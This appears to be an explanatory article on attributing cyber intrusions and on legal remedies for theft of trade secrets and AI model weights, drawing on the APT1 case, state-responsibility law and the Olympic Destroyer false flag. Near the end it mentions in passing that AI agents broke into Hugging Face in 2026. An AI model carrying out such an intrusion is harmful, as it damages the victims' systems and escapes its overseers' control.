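# Attributing Cyber Intrusions and Remedies for Theft of Trade Secrets and Model Weights

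## Basic terms: trade secrets, weights and attribution

In computer security, attribution means establishing which machine, person, organisation or state is responsible for an intrusion or theft. When someone steals a company's trade secrets or the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make the model work), the owner usually has to identify the thief, show what they took and whether a rival used it, and find a law or sanction that applies to the thief, who may live in a country that will not extradite them. Most of the well-documented attempts to do this since 2013 went through US courts and agencies, so most of the terms come from US law.

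### Trade secrets

Under federal law, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret and that has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), can include formulas, designs, methods, processes and program code, in any form of storage. Facts that an employee memorised on the job can also be trade secrets if they meet the same test, according to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states.

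The taking must also be wrongful. Misappropriation covers acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, and disclosing or using such a secret without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage. They exclude reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and independent derivation (arriving at the same method unaided), so a defendant accused of stealing an idea is likely to claim that it developed the idea itself.

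A trade secret needs no registration and lasts as long as it stays secret. A patent, by contrast, gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited term in exchange for publication, typically within 18 months of filing in the United States. Copyright arises automatically when an author fixes an original work, but it protects the work's expression, not its function. As an article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq explains, it does not extend to a model's architecture or training methods. Copyright also requires a human author, which makes it hard to apply to model weights, since they are numbers produced by a training run.

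That last condition is the weak point. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, decided in 1984, a pesticide maker objected to a government agency disclosing its test data. The Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to this kind of property: once others have the data, or may use them, the holder has lost the property interest, even if the data remain useful to the holder. A judge can order a thief to delete files and pay damages, but no order makes a competitor's engineers forget a method. (A theft that stays between the thief and one rival does not end legal protection, because the rest of the industry still lacks the information. The owner's head start over that rival may be gone all the same.)

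### Model weights and what a thief gains from them

A trained AI model consists of an architecture, which is the structure of its calculations, and weights, which are a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. The weights are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the owner cannot monitor what they do.

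The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about a model: the computing power, data and algorithmic work. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

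Frontier weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender somewhat because a bulk transfer is easier to notice than the theft of a document. Most staff also never need to read the whole file. But stealing a copy leaves the original in place, and the copy can be duplicated without limit. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

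A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), argues that stolen weights give a thief immediate capability, while stolen training methods give the capacity to build models and may remain useful for several generations of them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months, so a good set of methods could be worth years of progress. It is worth much less to a thief who lacks the data, chips and engineers to use it. Methods are also harder to guard than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

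Source code contains working implementations of such methods, but a thief would still have to pay for a training run. A chip design is of little use without access to a factory that can make the chip. Which asset is most valuable therefore depends on the thief. A criminal gang would probably rather have the weights, while a well-funded laboratory might prefer the methods.

A model's outputs are valuable in bulk, even though any customer can get them, because they can be used for distillation. This means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The student learns some of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost, without access to the teacher's weights.

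### Four ways of taking

In an intrusion, an outsider breaks into the owner's computers. CNN reported in September 2026 that Google's threat intelligence group had found hackers increasingly targeting proprietary models and source code. A dishonest insider already has access through their job. A partner, such as a supplier, a contractor or a customer testing an early version, receives the material in confidence and discloses it. In extraction through ordinary access, someone opens accounts, asks the model a great many questions and keeps the answers.

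The main dispute depends on the route by which the material got out. After an intrusion, the two sides argue about who did it. With an insider, access records often make the person fairly obvious, so the dispute is over what he took and for whom. When a partner leaks a file, the dispute is over who received it and what they had promised. The human routes deserve more attention than they tend to get, because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people, and weaknesses in personnel and procedure, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

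It is an open question whether distilling a model through ordinary access is theft. When US agencies accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of abusing distillation, they acknowledged that it is a standard technique. They objected to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and the use of proxies to get around providers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Under the statute, misrepresentation is an improper means and reverse engineering is not, and a company that opens accounts under false names to study how a product behaves is arguably doing both. The owner's case is also weaker because whatever a product shows its users is typically not secret, as Mondaq notes. Providers also can't simply cut off access. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described a trade-off between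 preventing misuse and keeping products easy to reach.

### Four questions

People often conflate four questions: whether something was taken, which machine and which person took it, who directed them, and whether a rival used it. Answering one can leave the others unanswered.

Owners mostly rely on records to determine whether something was taken. Logs may show a large transfer out of the network, or only that someone opened a file, which is weaker evidence. If nobody kept logs, the owner may never know. When someone extracts information through ordinary access, the provider has a record of every exchange, but no file has been taken.

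Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the standard guide to the next two questions, separates attribution to a machine, to the human at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. His example is an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which George has taken control of from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's leader recently had dinner with a Russian security officer, who complained about the San Francisco facility.

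Investigators can use technical forensics to trace the intrusion from San Francisco to Arkansas and, with a search warrant and some luck, to Greece. They cannot use it to prove that George was typing, because someone else may have had his password. They are even less able to use it to settle whether to blame Greece, China, the gang or Russia. Lin argues that assigning blame requires every kind of source, including informants, intercepted messages and past behaviour, and that the final step is partly a political judgment.

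Investigators rarely find one decisive clue, so they combine weak ones. If three independent clues each have a 30% chance of being misleading, the chance that all three mislead is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. A false flag (evidence planted to make an intrusion look like another actor's work) breaks that independence, because one forger can plant all three clues.

Direction is also easy to confuse with knowledge. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies judged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can be aware of something without having ordered it or paid for it. (China rejects the accusation altogether.)

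Evidence of whether a rival used the material is usually inside the rival's offices, where the victim's forensic team cannot go. A similar product proves little by itself because independent derivation is lawful. US law treats acquisition, disclosure and use as separate wrongs, so an owner can win without proving use, but the size of the loss often depends on whether the rival used the material.

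### Remedies and standards of proof

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which may lead to prison if the accused can be arrested. The owner can sue in a civil court for money and for an order that the defendant stop using the secret. The US Commerce Department can add a foreign company to its Entity List, after which exporters need a licence to send it US technology. Blocking sanctions freeze a party's property under US jurisdiction and bar US persons from dealing with that party. A government or a company can make a public attribution, which is a public statement that a named actor is responsible. The owner can also act on its own by closing accounts or cutting off a partner.

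These remedies do not all need the same amount of proof.

| Standard | Who applies it | What it takes | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence assessment | Analysts | A stated likelihood or level of confidence, with no fixed minimum | Public attribution, diplomatic protest |
| Reasonable cause | A US government committee | Specific facts pointing to involvement, or to a significant risk of it | Entity List |
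| Balance of probabilities | Judge or jury in a civil suit | More likely than not | Damages, court orders |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Jury or judge in a criminal trial | No reasonable doubt of guilt; no official percentage | Conviction |

The language of intelligence assessments causes the most confusion. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US agencies, defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, "very likely" as 80 to 95% and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. Confidence is rated separately, based on the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, and analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. "High confidence" therefore does not mean a 90% probability. Private firms borrow the confidence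 scale, and Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* uses "high confidence" for good, consistent reporting from several sources with few gaps. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official accusations mention evidence or a probability.

The standard for adding a company to the Entity List is lower than the consequences might suggest. Under the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rule *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of acting against them even if it has not yet done so.

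### An invented theft

Suppose an American AI company, Larkspur, discovers that one night in March an engineer's account copied two terabytes of weights to a rented server in Rotterdam. The engineer, Owen, says he was asleep. The card that paid for the server belongs to a contractor who works for Tern, a foreign rival. An intelligence agency has also intercepted a message in which a Tern manager thanks the contractor for "the delivery". Five months later Tern releases a model about as good as Larkspur's.

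Real juries do not assign probabilities, but numbers help illustrate the point. Suppose the card and the timing make it 60% likely that Tern obtained the weights, or odds of 3 to 2. If the intercepted message is four times as likely to exist if Tern obtained them as if it did not, the odds become 12 to 2, or about 86%. That is "very likely" on the intelligence scale, and a government might well name Tern in public. The evidence could also support adding Tern to the Entity List, since the card and the server are specific facts and a significant risk is enough.

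Larkspur can't use the message in its civil suit because the agency will not expose its source. Without it, the probability that Tern acquired the weights falls back to 60%, which is narrowly enough for Larkspur to win on acquisition. Larkspur would still lose on use, because even if Tern had a 70% chance of using the weights once it had them, the probability that it acquired and used them is only 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Tern's own research might also have produced a good model five months later.

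The prosecution of Owen also fails. The logs tie his account to the copying, but a stolen password would explain them equally well, and a jury that thinks he is only probably guilty must acquit. A bank transfer from the contractor to Owen might be enough to convict him, but it would not show that Tern ever ran the model.

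## Unit 61398: tracing intrusions to an army unit

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins, accused one unit of the Chinese army of stealing from at least 141 organisations. In 2010 the firm had said that Beijing might authorise such thefts but that nobody could determine how far it was involved. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) set out the evidence that changed the firm's mind, all of it unclassified. The report is still one of the clearest public examples of how investigators trace intrusions to a government.

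"APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled intruder who stays in a network for months or years. APT1 was Mandiant's label for one of the most prolific groups it tracked. In the intrusions Mandiant could date, the group kept its access for 356 days on average, and in one case for four years and ten months. It stole blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, price lists and executives' email. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation.

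### From many break-ins to one group

Mandiant first had to show that the same intruders were behind the break-ins. Analysts look for tools, infrastructure and habits that recur, and they call the break-ins that share them an intrusion set.

A trait shared by two intrusions is stronger evidence that the same group carried out both when the trait is rare. APT1 often used HTRAN, a traffic-relaying program that anyone could download, so finding it in two networks was weak evidence of a link. A custom backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder back in) was much stronger evidence if Mandiant had never seen it elsewhere, though the firm would not usually attribute a break-in on that alone.

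Domain names helped connect the cases. APT1's backdoors contacted particular domain names for instructions, and Mandiant attributed 2,551 of these names to the group. Many were under 107 domains that APT1 had registered since 2004. If the malware at two companies contacts addresses that the same person registered, one group probably broke into both.

Clustering intrusions by group can go wrong because groups share malware and hackers change employers, as Mandiant acknowledged. One APT1 programmer's tools also appeared in other groups' intrusions. Even correct clustering does not show where a group is located.

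### From the group to Shanghai

APT1's operators usually connected to victims through "hop points", mostly computers they had hacked for the purpose, so their traffic could appear to come from almost any country. Mandiant was able to observe some of these hop points and see who was connecting to them.

Between January 2011 and January 2013 it recorded 1,905 logins through Remote Desktop, a Microsoft tool for operating a distant computer as if sitting in front of it. They came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese and 790 were in Shanghai. HTRAN provided a separate check. An operator who relays traffic with it has to tell the program where to send the data, and in 767 uses the operators supplied 614 addresses. All but one belonged to the same four blocks of Shanghai addresses. An intruder can disguise where he is coming from, but he has to receive the data on a machine he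 controls. (That could still be a hacked machine in Shanghai.)

Remote Desktop also passes on the user's keyboard setting. In 1,849 of the sessions, or 97%, it was Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, whereas Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters. This is stronger evidence of the operators' language than of their location. An impostor could have faked the setting, but would have had to do so consistently for two years, on machines where he had little reason to think anyone was watching.

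Security Affairs noted that the 2013 report had no analysis of login times, but FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, released one in May 2014. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*, 97.5% of the logins fell on weekdays, and 75% fell between 8am and noon or 2pm and 6pm China time. The gap matches the two-hour lunch break of Chinese government offices. These hours suggest a salaried job, but they are weaker evidence of location because China shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan and Perth.

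Mandiant also described three of the people involved, who had been careless. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, so operators who wanted to use those sites found it easiest to log in from their hop points abroad, where Mandiant could see the logins.

- **UglyGorilla** registered APT1's earliest known domain in October 2004 and signed a piece of malware in 2007. Nine months before registering the domain, he had asked a professor on a Chinese army website whether China had "cyber troops". He later opened an account on a hacking forum from one of the Shanghai address blocks, and another site listed his real name as Wang Dong.
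- **DOTA** opened dozens of email accounts for sending deceptive messages. When Google texted a verification code to a Shanghai mobile number, he typed it in within seconds, so he presumably had the phone with him. He also used the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant interpreted as army shorthand for 2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section.
- **SuperHard** wrote malware, gave his location as Pudong New Area, a district of Shanghai, and offered online to write malicious programs for money.

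These trails connect the machines to people in Shanghai, but they are weaker evidence of a link to the army. The man who asked whether cyber troops exist was probably not yet one of them, and the programmer who advertised for freelance work could have been working for anyone. The password is the strongest hint of an army link, but that reading depends on a guess about what three letters mean.

### From Shanghai to the unit

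Mandiant then looked for an organisation in Shanghai that could run an operation of this size. Its candidate was Unit 61398, the cover number for the 2nd Bureau of the Third Department, the signals intelligence arm of the army's General Staff. In 2011 the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank, had described the unit as the department's main unit for targeting the United States and Canada.

Mandiant found that the unit recruited people with computer skills and good English, and that several of its members had published academic papers on subjects such as network security. Directories listed the unit's offices along Datong Road in Pudong. The central building has 12 storeys, and Mandiant estimated that it could hold about 2,000 people. Citing national defence, managers at the phone company China Telecom agreed in an internal memo to give the unit's fibre-optic cables special access to the company's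 channels.

Mandiant concluded that either APT1 was Unit 61398, or a secret, well-funded organisation of mainland Chinese speakers was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates.

Some of the parallels are weaker than they look. Mandiant stressed that 87% of the victims had their headquarters in English-speaking countries, but an American security firm would tend to find such victims whoever the thief was. APT1 targeted four of the seven industries China had marked as strategic, but it targeted 20 industries in all. Nearly all the Shanghai login addresses belonged to China Unicom, a different company from the one in the memo. Mandiant placed two of the address blocks in Pudong because their registration gives a contact on Pudong Avenue. The contact has a China Unicom email address, so the street address may only show where the phone company's administrator works.

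### Rival explanations

Jeffrey Carr, who ran the security firm Taia Global, was the most persistent critic. In *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*, he accused Mandiant of "expectation bias", or concluding that China was responsible because it expected to. Softpedia's *Experts Criticize Report on Cyberattacks Launched by Chinese Military* quoted his main demand, that Mandiant should have systematically ruled out competing hypotheses and then stated its finding in probabilistic terms.

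The method he had in mind, analysis of competing hypotheses, starts with a list of suspects. For each suspect, the analyst asks whether each piece of evidence would be surprising if that suspect were responsible. Evidence that fits every suspect equally well does not help choose between them, however much of it there is. In another post, *Who Are The Players in China's Targeting of Foreign Technology IP?*, Carr (2013) named foreign intelligence services and professional hacking crews that operate from China or through Chinese servers. Here is a rough version of the exercise.

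| Evidence | What it supports | Who else might leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare malware, shared domains | One group carried out the break-ins | Separate teams with a common supplier |
| Shanghai addresses | The operators work in Shanghai, or through it | Foreigners using hacked Chinese machines |
| Keyboard setting | The operators read Simplified Chinese | Any mainland group, or an impostor |
| Office hours | Hacking is their day job | A contractor, another agency, or an impostor |
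| Online personas | Particular people took part, some of them in Shanghai | Freelancers who live there |
| Datong Road, recruitment, the memo | The unit probably does this kind of work nearby | Another Chinese agency with a similar mission |

A foreign impostor is a poor explanation by this test. False flags do happen, as at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but this one would have had to begin with a domain registration in 2004 and continue for about eight years without a serious mistake. A Chinese contractor or another Chinese agency is a much better explanation, and could account for almost every row. Mandiant therefore has strong evidence that APT1 was a professional group working in Shanghai, but weaker evidence that it was Unit 61398.

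Most critics did not doubt that China was spying. The Internet Governance Project (2013) argued that 20 to 30 people could have run everything Mandiant documented, while Mandiant had estimated dozens or even hundreds of operators. It still thought they had "the assent or direct orders of some part of the Chinese government". The South African security firm Thinkst (2013) worried more about precedent. If the report set the standard for attribution, several incompatible theories about a future intrusion might all meet it. According to VOA, Beijing objected that internet addresses are an unreliable guide to where a hacker is. This objection holds for a single address but is weak against hundreds of them combined with the other evidence.

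### What the 2014 indictment added

On 19 May 2014 the United States charged five men, whom it identified as officers of Unit 61398, with 31 counts of hacking, identity theft, economic espionage and trade secret theft. One of them was Wang Dong, also known as UglyGorilla. A Bloomberg article in the South China Morning Post reported that his habit of leaving his initials in the logs of hacked computers had helped prosecutors build the case.

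The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), supplied three things that Mandiant lacked. First, it placed named officers in the unit, working near 208 Datong Road, the address of the 12-storey building Mandiant had identified. Second, it contained records from a company that manages domain names. Between intrusions, the hackers pointed their domains at harmless addresses, such as Gmail's, so that their malware's connections would not attract attention. They typically switched the domains on when offices opened in Shanghai, off at lunch and at the end of the day, and left them off at weekends. FireEye's login times show the same pattern and come from a different source, so a single error is unlikely to explain both. Third, the indictment offered a motive for the thefts, which coincided with business disputes.

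| Victim | What was happening | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a state firm | Pipe designs and executives' email |
| SolarWorld | Suing over Chinese solar imports | Cash-flow and cost data, and lawyers' letters |
| U.S. Steel | Fighting trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of over 1,700 servers |
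| Allegheny Technologies | In a joint venture, and a trade dispute, with a state steel firm | Login details of nearly every employee |
| United Steelworkers union | Campaigning against Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's email on strategy |
| Alcoa | Three weeks into a partnership with a state firm when the deceptive email arrived | Thousands of emails, by unidentified hackers |

The most direct link to a beneficiary was a contract with a state steel company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the unit assigned one of the five accused hackers to do programming for the company, including a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

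For Westinghouse and SolarWorld, prosecutors described what the files would enable a competitor to do, such as build a similar plant without paying for the research, but did not show that a competitor had done it. Most of the counts did not require proof of use, since 29 of the 31 concerned the hacking itself and related identity theft. The defendants stayed in China, so no jury has tested the evidence. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China called the evidence fabricated, summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

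Later that year, Rid and Buchanan (2014) of King's College London proposed a framework that fits this case well. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, they described attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels. At the tactical level, investigators use malware, logs and addresses to study how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, they ask what kind of campaign it was, including how the intruders organised it, what resources they needed and what they were after. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible, why they did it and what to do in response.

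Herbert Lin's scheme separates possible culprits (machine, person and responsible party), while Rid and Buchanan's separates tactical, operational and strategic work, which usually fall to different people. Mandiant's technicians were strong on the tactical questions, and the firm's clustering and staffing estimates answered many of the operational ones. The firm had to argue from resemblance on the strategic level. A government can do better because it has informants, intercepts and subpoenas, and can decide how much certainty it needs before it acts. Rid and Buchanan summed this up by calling attribution "what states make of it".

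Publishing findings at any level shows the intruders what to change. Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical indicators in 2013 and expected many to lose their value quickly. The firm later found that the groups it had exposed waited about 150 days before returning to their old level of activity, using altered infrastructure.

### When a state is legally responsible

Blaming a government politically is easier than holding it legally responsible. The usual rules come from the articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat much of their content as binding customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. A state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

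Under Article 4, anything a state organ does in that capacity counts as an act of the state, regardless of the organ's rank or function. An army unit is a state organ, and under Article 7 this rule holds even if the unit exceeded its instructions. If APT1 was Unit 61398, nobody has to prove that anyone in Beijing ordered the theft of Westinghouse's pipe designs. Mandiant's last and weakest step, identifying APT1 as Unit 61398, therefore matters a great deal legally.

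Private hackers come under Article 8. Their conduct counts as the state's if they are in fact acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state in carrying it out. Knowledge is not enough, and neither is approval. Mandiant's fallback argument, that a government which monitors the internet so closely must have known about APT1, would not satisfy this rule. (A state may have a separate duty to stop people from using its territory to harm others, but governments disagree about how that applies to hacking.)

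In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the contra rebels' abuses merely because it had financed, trained and equipped them. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed the abuses. An international criminal tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups in 1999, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

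### Contractors

Chinese agencies have increasingly bought their hacking from companies, which makes Article 8 the relevant rule. In March 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed charges against eight employees of i-Soon, a Shanghai-founded company, and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security. In *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, prosecutors alleged that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and of the Ministry of State Security between 2016 and 2023, and that it billed them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Its targets were mostly dissidents, news organisations and government bodies, so this was not chiefly a trade secrets case, but a company like this could just as easily sell access to a manufacturer's email.

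If the allegations are true, some of the hacks were done on a state's instructions and would satisfy Article 8. According to the allegations, a police officer in Chengdu directed i-Soon in December 2016 to take a New York newspaper's website offline, and it did. In another case, the ministry itself allegedly used i-Soon's software to help break into a newspaper employee's account, so Article 4 would apply.

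In other cases i-Soon hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. Its staff broke into the email server of a large American religious organisation and tried to sell access to the inboxes. At least one agency then expressed interest and gave further direction. On a strict reading, i-Soon is responsible for the break-in, and the state is responsible only for what it directed afterwards. Under Article 11, a state is also responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. A government that buys stolen email has arguably adopted the theft, but it has hardly acknowledged it if the purchase is secret.

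The case for state responsibility is even weaker for two other hackers charged on the same day, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) described them as driven by profit, and only some of their customers had ties to the Chinese government or military. Their victims included technology companies and defence contractors. The Treasury sanctioned both men, and prosecutors could charge them whether or not China was legally responsible for what they did. All 12 defendants remained at large when the charges became public.

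Earlier and later cases fall in between. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) charged two hackers with breaching a long list of high-tech companies and alleged that a state security officer had given one of them malware, which resembles arming the contras. In an indictment of hackers in Wuhan, the department alleged that contractors worked for a front company of the provincial state security department and that their aims included economic espionage. If the company was only a name that the provincial department used, a court might treat it as part of the state and have little need to ask whether the state controlled it.

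In August 2025 CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, joined allied governments in an advisory on Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into telecommunications networks around the world. The advisory attributed the activity to "state-sponsored" Chinese actors, and NSA (2025) said it had been "linked to" several China-based entities. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that three named companies allegedly supplied products and services to the Ministry of State Security and the army. If the companies sold tools that officers then used, the officers' conduct falls under Article 4. If company staff did the hacking, a claimant would have to show that the state instructed or controlled them. "Linked to" could describe either case, so the wording is adequate for warning network operators but not for a legal claim.

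### Is economic espionage unlawful between states?

Even perfect attribution may not be enough, because it is unclear which rule of international law a state breaks by stealing a company's secrets. Almost every country punishes espionage under its own criminal law, but no treaty generally bans peacetime spying between states, and many do it. Lawyers who think economic espionage is already unlawful usually rely on one of three rules, each of which has a gap.

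A hack might violate the sovereignty of the country where the computers are, but governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a remote intrusion can breach by itself. Britain has said that it is not. The ban on intervention in another state's affairs covers only coercion, and copying a file does not obviously coerce anyone. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect trade secrets. The most natural reading is that members must provide legal protection at home, and it is unsettled whether the agreement also forbids a government to steal secrets abroad. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the way a state carries it out may be.

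The United States has tried to separate spying for national security, which it does, from spying to help particular companies, which it says it does not do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes the 2014 charges as part of an effort to make that distinction an international norm. China had reason to doubt the distinction, because documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had spied on foreign companies, including the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and China's Huawei. The distinction is also harder to draw where the state owns much of industry.

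### The 2015 pledge and what followed

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise was political, and no court could enforce it. It went further than Article 8 on contractors, because a government can knowingly support a hacker it does not control. It did not cover political or military spying, so most of i-Soon's work would not have broken it.

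FireEye tried to measure the effect in *Red Line Drawn* (June 2016), which covered 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of networks they were actively compromising fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline was noticeable from mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. Between late 2015 and mid-2016, 13 groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

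There are several other explanations for the fall. The timing fits the indictment of May 2014 fairly well, and the threat of US sanctions in the summer of 2015 may have added to the pressure. Xi was also reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which would have made it riskier for officers to hack for a steel company on the side. The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a move from noisy army units to more careful groups under the Ministry of State Security would look like a decline in its figures. More than one of these explanations may be true, and the data cannot show how much each contributed. The pledge probably helped to keep the numbers down for a while, but much of the fall would likely have happened without it.

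US officials soon had evidence that theft was continuing. In 2017 the US Department of Justice charged three hackers at a Chinese security firm, alleging that they stole files containing trade secrets from one victim between December 2015 and March 2016. The alleged theft began less than three months after the pledge. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government, so the case does not prove that it broke the pledge.

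In December 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice charged two members of a group called APT10 and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. The group had hacked companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used them to reach the clients' intellectual property and business data. One such break-in exposed clients in at least 12 countries. A month before the charges, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had said publicly that China was well outside the bounds of the 2015 agreement.

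China has since begun to attribute intrusions publicly too. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as NSA operatives and offered a reward for them over alleged attacks on the Asian Winter Games there. In October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 hacking tools in a campaign dating back to 2022 against the centre that keeps China's official time. Neither accusation was about trade secrets, so even if both are true, they would not mean the United States broke the 2015 pledge.

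## The 2018 Olympics and Hugging Face: intrusions that were hard to attribute

Mandiant's case against Unit 61398 relied on similarities between break-ins. This method doesn't work if the intruder has deliberately copied someone else's habits, as happened at the 2018 Winter Olympics, or has no earlier break-ins to compare, as when AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The attack on the opening ceremony

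On 9 February 2018, as the opening ceremony began in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware started wiping computers that the organisers used to run the Games. The Wi-Fi failed, the official website went down and some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians rebuilt the network overnight. Researchers at Cisco named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

Three clues pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group that the US government links to North Korea. The code that erased files worked much like Lazarus' code, down to overwriting only the beginning of large files. One file name resembled names used in the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which investigators had blamed on Lazarus. The third clue looked the strongest. The Russian security firm Kaspersky found that one of the malware's files had a "Rich header" identical to that of an older Lazarus program, and that no other file in Kaspersky's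 collection had the same header.

A Rich header is a small block of data that Microsoft's programming tools insert into a Windows program. It lists the versions of the tools that built the program and how many components each produced. Microsoft has never documented it and many programmers don't know it is there, so analysts had treated it as something like a fingerprint.

The security firm Intezer matched fragments of the code to Chinese groups, and several analysts saw similarities to NotPetya, a destructive program that the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military that same month. North Korea also had little obvious reason to wreck the ceremony, since it had sent athletes and its leader's sister was in the stadium. Russia had more of a motive, because the International Olympic Committee had banned its team over doping.

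Kaspersky's Igor Soumenkov then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header listed tools from Visual C++ 6, which Microsoft released in 1998, but the program contained library code from Visual Studio 2010, so the 1998 tools could not have produced it. Kaspersky announced in March 2018 that someone had copied the header from an old Lazarus file into this one. It is hard to see how this could have happened by accident. North Korea could in theory have forged its own fingerprint badly to look framed, but it would have had to count on someone checking an obscure header closely enough to notice.

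### What a possible forger does to the odds

Suppose investigators suspect group A and start with even odds that A is guilty. They find three clues that A would certainly have left. Any other culprit would have had a 20% chance of leaving each one by coincidence, so each clue is five times as likely if A did it. If the clues are independent, the odds that A is guilty rise to 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1, a probability of over 99%.

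Now suppose there is a 10% chance that another culprit, if there was one, planted all three clues to frame A. There are two ways in which the clues could appear although A is innocent:

- A forger planted them: 0.1
- Nobody planted them, and all three are coincidences: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0072

The total is 0.1072. The clues were certain to appear if A did it, so the odds are 1 to 0.1072, or about 9.3 to 1. More clues of the same kind hardly help, because the odds cannot exceed one divided by the chance of forgery. Ten clues would give odds of almost 10 million to 1 if forgery were impossible, but just under 10 to 1 when it is possible.

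| Chance that another culprit planted the clues | Odds from three clues | Ceiling for any number of clues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 to 1 | No ceiling |
| 1% | 56 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 5% | 17 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 10% | 9.3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

This model overstates the case against A in one respect, because real groups don't leave all their habits behind every time. If A would leave the full set only half the time, the ceiling is halved. The model also understates the case by assuming that a forger makes no mistakes, when the Olympic forger made one.

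The starting odds also matter. Because North Korea had no apparent motive, an investigator might have started with a 20% probability that it was guilty. The three clues would raise that probability to about 70% if the chance of forgery was 10%, but only to about a third if it was 50%.

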